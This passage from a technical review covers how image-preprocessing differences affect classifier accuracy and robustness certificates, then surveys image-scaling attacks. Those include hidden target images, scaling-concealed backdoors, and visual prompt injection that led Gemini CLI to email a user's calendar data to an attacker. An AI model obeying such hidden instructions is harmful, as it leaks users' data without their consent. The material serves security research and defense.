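The table shows how several of these mismatches change the orange pixel. The reshape produces a pattern of three colors, and the table shows one of them.

| Mismatch | The pixel becomes | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conversion to limited range and back | (201, 120, 40) | 1 level |
| BT.709 coefficients for BT.601 data | (208, 123, 36) | 8 levels |
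| Limited range decoded as full range | (189, 119, 49) | 11 levels |
| Display P3 converted to sRGB in only one pipeline | (213, 115, 0) | 40 levels |
| Linear light in place of sRGB values | (147, 48, 5) | 72 levels |
| Red and blue swapped | (40, 120, 200) | 160 levels |
| Reshape in place of a transpose | (120, 40, 200) | 160 levels |
| Division by 255 twice | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | 199 levels |

Reshaping and wrong scaling destroy so much of the image that accuracy should collapse on any ordinary test set. A channel swap leaves shapes intact, so its effect depends on how much the model relies on color, but it should still be noticeable on colorful images.

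Accuracy tests often miss the smaller mismatches. *SysNoise* found that converting images to YUV and back lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks by less than 0.3 percentage points. For the networks Wang and colleagues tested, switching the decoder between OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 points. Robustness certificates are far more sensitive. Changing about one in nine pixel values by one level uses up an L2 radius of 0.5 on a 224-by-224 color crop. Decoding limited-range images as full range exceeds even a radius of 8 levels, though the images only look a little flat.

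Other mismatches are large but affect only certain files. A test set of JPEG photographs can't reveal that a pipeline discards the alpha channel, because JPEG files don't have one. If the files have already been converted to upright 8-bit sRGB, the test set also can't reveal how the pipeline handles orientation tags, color profiles or 16-bit values.

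## Benchmarks of how preprocessing changes alter predictions

When the mismatch m exceeds the certified radius, the guarantee no longer applies, but the model may still give the right label. Measuring how often it does requires experiments that keep the model's weights fixed, run the same files through two versions of the preprocessing, and compare accuracy or individual predictions.

### From single pictures to ImageNet-S

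In 2019, Li and colleagues changed one preprocessing step at a time and reported what Inception-v3 predicted for individual pictures. They swapped channels and layouts, replaced bilinear resizing with nearest-neighbor sampling, and left out the crop, which normally keeps the central 87.5% of a picture. They expect the crop to matter most when the margins contain meaningful content, as in a photograph of a framed painting. The examples show that changing one step can change a prediction, but there are too few to estimate how often this happens.

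Wang and colleagues measured the effect of image preprocessing on accuracy across a full test set. Their ImageNet-S dataset stores ImageNet images as preprocessed tensors, produced with three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six resize methods (nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic, each from Pillow and from OpenCV). They ran 13 pretrained networks on these tensors. The accuracy gap between a network's best and worst resize methods ranged from 1.2 percentage points for ResNet-101 to 2.0 for the smallest MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. ResNet-50 scored 76.7% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbor method and 78.0% with OpenCV's bilinear method.

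That best score is odd because, according to the paper, the networks were trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear filter. Yet all 13 did better with OpenCV's, and better still with DALI, Nvidia's image-loading library, which Wang and colleagues ran as an extra comparison.

### SysNoise and its baseline

*SysNoise* probably explains the oddity. It repeats the experiment on 26 classification networks and states that they were trained with DALI. Its accuracies for the four MobileNetV2 networks match the DALI column of the earlier paper, so the earlier paper most likely tested the same networks, which had been trained with DALI.

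*SysNoise* also covers object detection and segmentation (labeling every pixel). The table shows the loss for each swap, in percentage points of accuracy for classification and in points on the usual 0-to-100 scores for detection and segmentation. The resize tests used as many as 11 methods.

| Network and task | Decoder, average | Resize, average | Resize, worst | RGB to YUV and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
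| MCUNet, classification | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV2, classification | 1.39 | 1.48 | 2.43 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, classification | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| Swin-Tiny, classification | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, detection | 0.02 | 1.12 | 3.15 | 0.10 |
| DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50, segmentation | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Resizing causes the largest drop in most rows, and small networks lose more than large ones. MCUNet, built for microcontrollers, loses over nine points with the worst resize. The color round trip hardly affects convolutional networks but lowers the scores of the transformers (ViT and Swin) by 0.46 to 1.21 points.

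I doubt the decoder column isolates the effect of decoding. The standard MobileNetV2 scores 73.12% with DALI and about 71.74% with Pillow's bilinear resize, and choosing Pillow, OpenCV or FFmpeg as the decoder changes the latter score by less than 0.02 points. Three different decoders are unlikely to all lower the score by the same 1.4 points. It seems more likely that leaving DALI also changed something else, perhaps the resize, since switching from Pillow's bilinear filter to OpenCV's raises the score by 0.65 points.

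The detection results are consistent with this. The detection networks were trained with Pillow, and changing the decoder lowered their scores by at most 0.04 points. *SysNoise* concludes that decoding affects classification but not detection or segmentation, though the different baselines alone could produce that contrast.

For the same reason, adding the columns would count some losses twice. MobileNetV2's accuracy is 70.69% with its worst resize method, Pillow's nearest-neighbor sampling. *SysNoise* attributes the whole drop from 73.12% to resizing, although more than half of it already appears in the decoder column. Its headline losses, 9.97 points for MCUNet and 3.95 for ResNet-50, also include the effects of changes inside the model, such as lower numerical precision.

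### Training on several pipelines at once

A network trained with only one kind of resize may depend on it. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately with each of their six resizes, and once more with a resize picked at random during training. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the combinations.

| Trained with | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic |
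|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 72.17 | 75.35 | 74.07 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.87 | 75.99 | 76.00 | 76.06 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 75.27 | 76.68 | 76.44 |
| All six, at random | 76.15 | 75.88 | 76.44 | 76.33 |

The size of the drop depends on the direction of the swap. A network trained on Pillow's smooth, antialiased images loses 4.4 points when it gets jagged ones from nearest-neighbor sampling, while the reverse swap causes a 1.1-point drop. Randomly mixing resize methods during training narrows the range across all six to 0.7 points but lowers the score on Pillow's bilinear filter by 0.4 points, which is a good tradeoff for a team that can't control the production library.

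Mixing decoders also helped. In that experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on images from Pillow's decoder lost 1.1 points with FFmpeg's, although the 13 pretrained networks had differed by at most 0.05 points between the same decoders. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. *SysNoise* reports the same numbers for both mixing experiments, so it doesn't count as a replication.

Mixed training is only a partial remedy for a certified model. It changes the weights, so the team has to certify the new network, and it doesn't change m, which depends on the preprocessing, not the model. It might enlarge the certified radii, but nobody measured those in these experiments.

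Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images, has had mixed results against preprocessing changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the strongest version reduced the range of ResNet-50's accuracy across the six resizes from 5.0 points to 1.0, but it also lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 53.1%. *SysNoise* found that adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the decoder or the resize changed.

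*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) ran ImageNet-S on 49 architectures with matched training and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the benchmark's settings. EfficientNet-B4 varied least, followed by DenseNet-201 and ResNeXt-50. Adversarial training increased the variation for convolutional networks and reduced it for transformers. For the transformer ViT-B/16, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.65 to 0.39 points. A better training recipe alone gave 0.41, and adding adversarial training lowered that only to 0.38, so most of the benefit was available without adversarial training.

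The three papers come from overlapping teams, but their findings on convolutional networks conflict. The measure may partly explain this. A classifier that gives every picture the same label has a standard deviation of zero, and a network that has already lost 20 points of accuracy has fewer correct predictions that could become wrong.

### Flip rates

A *flip* is a change in the model's top prediction between two versions of the same picture. Counting flips doesn't require labels, unlike measuring accuracy. Shocher counted them in his comparison of shrinking a photograph in one step and in five. He took three overlapping crops from each of the 50 scenes and ran two classifiers trained on ImageNet. As a control, he added random noise to the picture resized in one step, with the same root-mean-square size as the difference between the one-step and five-step versions.

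| Resize method | ResNet-18: flips from five steps | ResNet-18: flips from equal noise | MobileNetV3-Small: flips from five steps | MobileNetV3-Small: flips from equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow Lanczos | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Pillow bicubic | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Pillow bilinear | 16.7% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 37.6% |
| OpenCV area | 20.7% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 28.7% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 48.9% |
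| scikit-image cubic, antialiased | 34.0% | 49.6% | 44.0% | 55.1% |

For four of the six methods, these flip rates are well above MCUNet's largest accuracy loss of 9.31 points. Shocher concludes that predictions depend on the resize path, but not that classifiers are unusually fragile to resizing, because noise of the same size flipped at least as many predictions for every library method he tested. The rates also don't measure changes in accuracy, since the test used no labels and a flip can correct a mistake.

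The percentages are also unreliable estimates for a library swap because both paths use the same library and five successive resizes are an unusual pipeline. The scenes come from a collection made for research on camera zoom, and a classifier may be uncertain from the start about a street view without a clear ImageNet object. A direct comparison of Pillow with OpenCV on labeled photographs would be easy to run and more useful to someone deploying a model.

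The noise control is relevant to certificates because whether a change falls inside a certified ball depends only on its Euclidean length. For these classifiers, the errors from resizing were, if anything, milder than random ones.

### A fetal head squeezed to fit

Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, tested a resize difference that is easy to see, unlike those described so far. Their network outlines the head in an ultrasound image, and software then fits an ellipse to the outline and computes the circumference. The network was trained on landscape images of 768 by 512 pixels from hospital machines. A handheld probe costing $1,350 produced portrait frames of 987 by 1424 pixels.

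Resizing such a frame directly to the network's input size makes the head less than half as tall as it should be for its width. Letterboxing shrinks the frame evenly and fills the rest of the input with black. A two-pass method uses letterboxing to find the head, then crops around it and runs the network again. Gao and colleagues tested all three methods on the same 18 images with the same five trained copies of the network, and mapped each outline back to the original frame before measuring it, so that only the preprocessing differed.

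Direct resizing gave a mean error of 49.45 mm against the hospital's measurement, on heads with an average circumference of 312 mm. Letterboxing gave 16.59 mm and the two-pass method 16.12 mm. With direct resizing, the model underestimated every head's circumference. The five copies had given similar results on hospital images, but with direct resizing their mean errors had a standard deviation of 12.03 mm, compared with 0.57 mm for letterboxing.

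Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the deterioration to preprocessing. That share is correct only if the increases are compared as factors, because direct resizing triples an error that had already grown sevenfold from 2.34 mm on hospital images. In millimeters, direct resizing accounts for roughly 70% of the increase. Either way, its effect is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 18, but the half-millimeter difference between letterboxing and the two-pass method could be. The hospital measurement is an imperfect reference, because hand tracings of the same handheld images differed from it by 10.44 mm on average.

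The hospital test set could not have revealed this fault because its pictures already have the network's proportions, so direct resizing and letterboxing perform the same calculation on them. A certificate around one of those pictures would hold under both pipelines, with m = 0, but would give no useful guarantee for a portrait frame.

### What an average can hide

In ImageNet-S, ResNet-50 scored 77.40% with Pillow's bilinear filter and 76.76% with Pillow's nearest-neighbor sampling, a difference of 317 correct answers on 50,000 test images. The number of changed predictions could be as low as 317, if every change went from right to wrong. It could be as high as 22,919, or 46% of the images, if the network got no image wrong with both filters, since only images it got right both times are sure to keep their label.

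Both extremes are implausible, but the published averages don't narrow the range. In a more ordinary case, a swap tested on 1,000 images might make 40 right answers wrong, make 30 wrong answers right, and change 50 wrong answers to different wrong answers. Accuracy would fall by one percentage point, while 12% of the predictions would change.

An average score can hide a loss in one category. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) compared resizing pictures to 512 pixels with leaving them at their native size. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random fake above a random real picture, so 0.5 is guessing. Without resizing, one version of the detector's overall score fell only from 0.740 to 0.735. Its score on fakes from the generator BigGAN fell from 0.812 to 0.605, so it must have improved on some other generators. A second version's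 score on BigGAN fakes fell from 0.911 to 0.528, close to guessing.

Real devices differ in more than one preprocessing step. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on one or more phone models, with compression and the phones' image processing among the causes. This experiment is probably closer to deployment conditions than a test that changes one step, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any single step.

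*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studied a related problem: which predictions flip when a trained model is converted to run on phones in 8-bit arithmetic. When the conversion preserved accuracy, the model's margin (how far its top choice was ahead) predicted which inputs would flip, and different converters tended to flip the same ResNet-50 inputs. When the conversion was bad enough to flip a large share of inputs, confident predictions changed too. If preprocessing behaves the same way, a small mismatch would mostly flip pictures with a small certified radius or none, while a severe one, such as the squeezed ultrasound frame, would also flip pictures with a large radius.

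### Averages over ordinary files are not worst cases

*SysNoise* includes what it calls a worst-case study, which starts with one network and adds the most harmful swap from each category in turn. This finds a pipeline with low average accuracy, while a certificate has to hold for every input in its set. Even for the 11 resizes alone, a stricter measure would be the share of pictures that the network gets right under all of them. That share can't exceed the accuracy under the worst single resize and may be well below it.

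*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) searches for inputs on which a medical model gives different predictions on two software stacks. It looks for a small perturbation that leaves the reference stack's prediction unchanged but makes the other stack's prediction differ from it. Tests on the reference stack alone would never find such an image. The same search would work for preprocessing, with P and P' in place of the two stacks.

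Cakiroglu and colleagues describe colliding pairs, which are different images that become indistinguishable to a model after resizing. They resized ten pairs with the different modes of Pillow and TorchVision and found that each pair collides under only one filter, whichever library applies it. For pairs that collide under bicubic, switching to another filter would therefore pass the model a difference that resizing had previously removed. An average over ordinary photographs would not reveal this.

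### The missing measurement

These studies report accuracy, prediction flips or errors in millimeters, but none measures certified accuracy after a library swap. Their results can therefore refute a certificate but can't confirm one. If replacing P with P' flips an image's prediction, any correct certificate around the tensor from P must have a radius no larger than m. If the prediction doesn't flip, the result places no limit on the radius.

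The experiment would not be hard to run with 500 ImageNet photographs and a smoothed ResNet-50 (σ = 0.5). Researchers would certify each picture using Pillow's bilinear filter and record the radius R. They would then process the original files with each of the other five resizes in ImageNet-S, measure m for every picture, and report two numbers for each resize. The first is the *transferred* certified accuracy at a radius ρ, which is the share of pictures that are classified correctly and have R − m of at least ρ. The second is the certified accuracy after certifying again around the new tensors. They could check the results by looking for flips in the smoothed classifier's predictions, because a picture with m below R should never flip, apart from the small failure probability that smoothing allows.

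The two numbers could differ greatly. On face photographs, the typical distance between Pillow's bilinear and bicubic results was equivalent to 2.0 on a 224-by-224 crop. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can't certify a radius above about 1.9. If ImageNet pictures behave like those faces, almost no certificate would still hold after the change of filter. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, the same change lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, trained with Pillow's bilinear filter, by only 0.06 points, so certifying again would probably give nearly the original result.

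Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each picture. At that rate, certifying 500 pictures under all six resizes would take just under four days on one graphics processor. Computing the transferred accuracy requires only the first of those six runs, plus the time to resize the files and subtract the tensors. A team that already has certificates could compute it in minutes.

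## Image-scaling attacks in experiments and on deployed products

The benchmarks in the last section used unaltered photographs. An attacker can design an image file for a particular resize operation, so that a person who opens it sees a sheep while the model receives a picture of a wolf. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated such image-scaling attacks on common libraries and commercial services. Figures without a named source are calculations.

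### The attack as an optimization problem

The attacker chooses two pictures. The source S is the full-size picture that people should see. The target T, which has the model's input size, is the picture that the model should receive. The attacker then looks for the smallest change Δ to the source that makes its resized version match the target:

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖resize(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

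where every pixel of S + Δ must stay between 0 and 255. The tolerance ε limits how far any resized pixel may be from the target. Xiao and colleagues set it to 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels, so the model receives an almost perfect copy of T. (In the null-space pairs described earlier the reverse happens: the full-size picture visibly changes and the resized one stays the same.)

Because the resize is linear, this is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle well. The optimization doesn't involve the model, so an attacker needs to know the resizing method and output size but not the model's weights or training data, and one file can fool many models that share the same resize.

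Image-scaling attacks work poorly for some pairs of source and target images. If the source is only slightly larger than the target, too many of its pixels affect the result. Xiao and colleagues also note that hiding a black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots. Cropping or filtering before the resize can also disrupt the attack, unless the attacker knows about those steps and allows for them.

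### Why so few pixels decide the result

In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced the weakness to the shrink factor s and the filter width w, which is the number of source pixels the filter uses along each axis. Neighboring output pixels lie s source pixels apart, so a filter narrower than s skips some of the pixels in between. The share of source pixels that affect the output is at most (w/s)².

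Suppose a pipeline shrinks a photograph from 2240 by 2240 pixels to 224 by 224 with bilinear interpolation and no antialiasing. Then s is 10 and w is 2, so at most 4% of the pixels (200,704 of 5,017,600) affect the output, and an attacker can leave the rest untouched. With nearest-neighbor sampling, the share is 1%. The share falls with the square of the shrink factor, so an attacker who supplies the photograph can reduce it further by choosing a larger image.

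A resize with a low Euclidean gain also makes a scaling attack easier to see, because the attacker must change the source image more. When shrinking an image by a factor of 4, moving one output pixel by 100 levels requires changing one source pixel by 100 levels under nearest-neighbor sampling, four under bilinear interpolation without antialiasing, and all sixteen under block averaging. The root-mean-square change over the 4-by-4 block is 25, 50 and 100 levels, respectively.

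### Which library functions are vulnerable

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0. The table gives the filter width along one axis, in source pixels.

| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2s |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4s |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6s |
| Area | s | s | s |

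They then attacked these functions with 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures and checked whether the image classifier VGG19 assigned the resized image to the target's class. The attack succeeded with nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic resizing in all three libraries, though its success rate was lower with Pillow's bilinear filter, at 87%.

The altered file also has to look like the source. Quiring and colleagues tested this by showing altered pictures to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the shrink factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters, which widen as the shrink factor grows, they always spotted the hidden picture. The vulnerable functions are therefore nearest-neighbor sampling in all three libraries, and bilinear and bicubic resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow. Lanczos resizing in OpenCV is probably vulnerable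 too, since Quiring and colleagues left it out of the main tests because it behaved much like bicubic.

These library versions are old, but OpenCV 5.0.0 has the same weakness. In Shocher's audit, it still kept its cubic and Lanczos filters at a fixed width.

### Defenses against attackers who know about them

The simplest defense is a resize that weights every pixel equally, such as area scaling. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks to test it. One spreads the change evenly over each block, and the other changes as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target's class, but they overwrote so much of the source that parts of the target were visible in every altered file. The average PSNR between the source and the altered file was 8.6 decibels for the even change, a typical difference of about 95 levels, and 6.7 decibels for the sparse change. Quiring and colleagues count anything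 below 15 decibels as a failed attack.

They also made the attack easier by choosing the most similar source for each target and keeping the 100 best pairs. This raised the averages to 16 and 12 decibels, but the target was still visible. Against Pillow's widened filters, they tried an attack that concentrated the change on a few pixels. It worked on none of 120 pairs with the bilinear filter and on one with the bicubic filter, but the target was plainly visible in that one.

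A wide filter stops the attacker from choosing the label but doesn't always restore the right one, since the altered pixels still contribute a little. For this reason, and for teams that must keep a narrow filter, Quiring and colleagues propose repairing the image before resizing it. Their method replaces each pixel that the resize will use with the median of its neighborhood, excluding other pixels that the resize will use. A faster version uses a random neighbor instead of the median.

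Both versions blocked every attack that had worked before. With the median, VGG19 gave at least 99.6% of the attack images the same prediction as their source images, and kept its prediction for at least 98.9% of unaltered images. With random neighbors, the figures ranged from 88% to 98%. An attacker who knows about the median repair has to rewrite a large part of each neighborhood. Such attacks began to succeed when around 40% of the pixels were changed, but changing 20% already left clear traces.

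*Adversarial Preprocessing* describes this as a rare success for defenses in adversarial machine learning and attributes it to the simple structure of resizing. *Decamouflage* (2020), which proposes detecting attacks instead, argues that the defenses don't fit existing scaling algorithms and that the repair lowers picture quality. The lower quality seems to have had little effect on VGG19's predictions on unaltered images.

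The repair also complicates certification because it adds a preprocessing step, which the team has to include in P or account for in m. The median has a gain of 1 in L∞. In L2, each pixel belongs to four overlapping neighborhoods and can be the median of all of them, so changing one pixel by one level can change four repaired pixels by one level. Combined with nearest-neighbor sampling, the L2 gain can reach 2 instead of 1, which would halve the raw radius, a drawback that area scaling does not have.

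### Attacking the resize and the model together

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined the attack on the resize with an attack on the model. Their attacker sees only the label the system returns and searches by trial and error for a change to the image that makes the label wrong. The search treats the resize, any scaling defense and the model as one system. They found that most existing scaling defenses were ineffective against this approach and that standard label-only attacks did significantly better when exploiting a vulnerable resize. They also demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service.

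This doesn't contradict the results of Quiring and colleagues. An attacker who wants to deliver a complete second picture needs a change of about 95 levels per value, whereas one who only wants to fool a model may need far less. Suppose a change with a Euclidean length of 3 on the 0-to-1 scale is enough to flip the label of a 224-by-224 picture. If that picture is scaled down from a 2240-by-2240 photograph by nearest-neighbor sampling, a change of the same length to the photograph is enough, which is a root-mean-square difference of 0.2 levels. Block averaging raises the required length tenfold, to 30, but the difference is still only 2 levels, and nobody would see the change in either case.

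A certificate is useful against this second kind of attacker. If the tensor radius is 3, a change of length 3 to the tensor can't flip the label, and with block averaging the raw radius is 30 before rounding. Averaging also makes a complete hidden picture visible. Neither protection covers changes between these two extremes. A difference of 10 levels per value, for example, has a length of about 150 in the large photograph, which is far outside the certificate, and it can be hard to notice in a textured picture.

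### Detecting altered files

A team that only prevents attacks won't learn that somebody tried one, and for training data the attempt itself matters. An attacker can use scaling to hide a *backdoor*, a small pattern that teaches the model to give a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. People checking the training pictures at full size would not see the pattern.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compared two kinds of detector. Frequency methods detect the peaks that regularly spaced altered pixels produce at predictable positions in the image's frequency spectrum. Spatial methods compare the file with a copy that they have either repaired or shrunk and enlarged again. The experiments covered nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbor sampling in Pillow. The table gives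 average accuracy in percent on equal numbers of altered and unaltered files, so guessing would score about 50.

| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Small backdoor added |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, distance of peaks from expected positions | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| Frequency, strength at expected positions | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| Spatial, median repair | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| Spatial, shrink and enlarge, compared by PSNR | 98.5 | 49.7 |
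| Spatial, repair compared patch by patch at the sampled pixels | 96.5 | 76.4 |
| Frequency, peak counting from *Decamouflage* | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The peak-counting method fails because harmless pictures can have peaks too, for example from a radiator grille. The better frequency methods check for peaks only where a scaling attack would leave them.

The frequency methods lost their lead when the attacker knew about the detector. Quiring, Müller and Rieck tampered with the spectrum and cut the peak-distance method's accuracy on whole-image attacks to about 50%, while 98% of the attacks still worked. The altered images lost some brightness and contrast. Quiring and colleagues expect the whole-image spatial methods to hold up, because enlarging a shrunken image can't hide what the shrinking revealed, but they didn't test this with a new adaptive attack. For the median repair, they rely on the 2020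 tests. They recommend combining frequency and spatial detectors.

The low false-alarm rates are uncertain because each test used only about 290 unaltered pictures. No false alarms in 290 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which could mean 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million pictures a day. The detection rates also don't apply to the joint attack of Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, which the study leaves out because that attack depends on the model.

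### What the attack does to a certificate

As with pictures hidden behind an alpha channel, a certificate computed at run time is still true, but it applies to the attacker's picture. For the altered sheep photograph, it guarantees the label "wolf" and nothing about the sheep. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would succeed even against a network that was robust to adversarial examples.

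Certificates computed in advance don't help either. Suppose the team had certified the wolf picture itself at an L∞ radius of 4 levels. The attack's tolerance is only about 2.5 levels, so the tensor from the altered file would lie inside the certified ball. The certificate would then guarantee that the model gives this tensor the same label as the wolf picture, which is what the attacker wants.

The attack also does not violate a certificate for the original sheep photograph. For a 224-by-224 color picture, a typical difference of 95 levels between the resized sheep and the wolf corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 144 on the 0-to-1 scale, almost 50 times the largest radius in the ImageNet table of Cohen and colleagues. Nearest-neighbor sampling has a gain of 1, so the full-size file must change by at least as much, and the transfer condition correctly excludes the altered file.

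People still see the same sheep because, at a shrink factor of 10, the change affects only one pixel in a hundred and has a root-mean-square size of 9.5 levels over the whole photograph. A Euclidean ball poorly describes "files that look the same", and no realistic increase in its radius would include this file. With block averaging, the change would need a length of about 1,440, or 95 levels everywhere, which people would notice.

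### Cloud services in 2019

Xiao and colleagues tested image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent without access to their code. They first inferred each service's input size and resizing filter from its answers to probe images, which took at most 150 images and a few minutes. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary queries to recover preprocessing settings of vision-language models, including GPT and Claude models.

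For the main test, they hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for all 935. Azure returned the tag "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of them.

This is strong evidence that the services processed the hidden picture, though with only one target. It is weaker evidence that the attack would have deceived anyone, because no viewers judged the altered files. The photographs measured 800 by 600 pixels, so shrinking them to 224 by 224 reduces the dimensions by factors of only 3.6 and 2.7. With a bilinear filter of width 2, up to 42% of the pixels affect the result. In the later study, the 36 participants missed most hidden pictures only at factors above 5. A modern phone photograph of 4032 by 3024 pixels would suit an attacker much better, since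 the factors are 18 and 13.5 and at most 1.6% of the pixels affect the result.

Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem to Xiao and colleagues and were working on fixes when the paper appeared. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz later attacked a commercial service successfully, which suggests that such weaknesses persisted in commercial products but doesn't show whether any of these four companies had fixed theirs.

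### Hidden instructions in Google's products

Vision-language models can read text in images, which gives attackers a new use for image scaling. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in a model's input, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. If the text becomes legible only after downscaling, the user who supplies the image has no reason to suspect it.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated image-scaling attacks on deployed products in August 2025, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The targets were Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio (a tool for developers), Gemini's web interface and API, and Google Assistant on an Android phone, as well as Genspark, another company's product. In the most serious case, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google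 Calendar to an attacker's email address.

Besides the weak resize, the theft depended on the default configuration of Gemini CLI's connection to Zapier, a service that links applications. That configuration approved every action without asking the user. A confirmation step would at least have given the user a chance to stop the email.

Trail of Bits gives no number of trials or success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. They have an advantage over most laboratory tests because the products did the downscaling themselves. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture to the user while the model received the smaller one. The post reports no reply or fix from Google or Genspark, and it can't show whether current versions of these products are still vulnerable.

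Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling where equal weighting does no harm, but Trail of Bits considers it unreliable to look for the least vulnerable algorithm. It prefers limiting the size of uploads so that no downscaling is necessary. If a product does have to downscale images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version that the model receives. It also says that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

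The disagreement arises partly because the sources consider different kinds of images. Quiring and colleagues tested whether an attacker could replace one photograph with another, which takes large changes across the whole picture. A short line of text covers less area and can be legible at low contrast. Area scaling preserves faint, broad strokes, so a person may not notice all the text that the model reads.

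### Reported success rates in 2025 and 2026

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) uses the target model's answers to improve altered images step by step. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt. The results section instead reports 87 successes in 100 trials with one search method and 91 in 100 with another. It gives no results for the nonadaptive attacks. All the trials used images from a set of 20.

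Other details also weaken the claim. With the first search method, successful attacks took an average of 23.4 rounds, each of which requires an answer from the model, yet the paper reports only 12.5 calls to the model per trial. Success apparently included any unintended classification or response, which is much easier to achieve than making the model follow a hidden instruction. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible but didn't test this with viewers, and the average change was about 22 levels with one method and 18 with the other. Above all, the experiment can't show that downscaling caused the errors, because it had no control in which the model received the same altered pictures at a size that needed no shrinking.

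Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more careful study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated 300 textured scenes with text hidden in the texture and sent each one to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash, once at 512 by 512 pixels and once at 64 by 64. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden text in the small version but not in the large one. The average success rate was 58.75%, with individual models between 54% and 63%.

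Zhao and colleagues shrank the pictures themselves, so this figure measures what the models read in tiny images, not what the companies' own preprocessing reveals. The average fell quickly with less extreme downscaling, to 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 by 224 and 5.60% at 336 by 336. Image models commonly take inputs of 224 pixels or more, so the last two figures are more relevant to ordinary use. Some of these successes may come from chance variation between two answers, because the study didn't measure how often a model's report changes when it is given the same picture twice.

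The attack doesn't depend on a narrow filter. Zhao and colleagues used Lanczos resizing, and the shrinking probably works by averaging out the fine texture and leaving the broad shapes of the letters. This would explain why smoothing didn't help. In a separate test on 100 pictures with a smaller Qwen model, the attack succeeded on 68% without a defense and on 67% to 69% after area resampling, median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring or random masking. (The median filter treated every pixel alike, unlike the selective repair of 2020.)

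ScaleGuard, their own detector, worked better. It has a model read each picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects the picture if text repeatedly appears only in the smaller versions. On 70 attack images, it reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker adapted once, it reduced the rate on 40 new images from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in the two tests, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. Reading each picture ten times would also require a lot of computation for a busy service.

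The success rates depend heavily on how strictly a judge decides whether a model has reported the text. In the first ScaleGuard test, a stricter judge that required an exact match put the success rate without the defense at 15.7% instead of 61.4%. With the defense, it was 5.7%. The detector still cut the rate by more than half, but the absolute rates are a poor measure of how dangerous the attack is.

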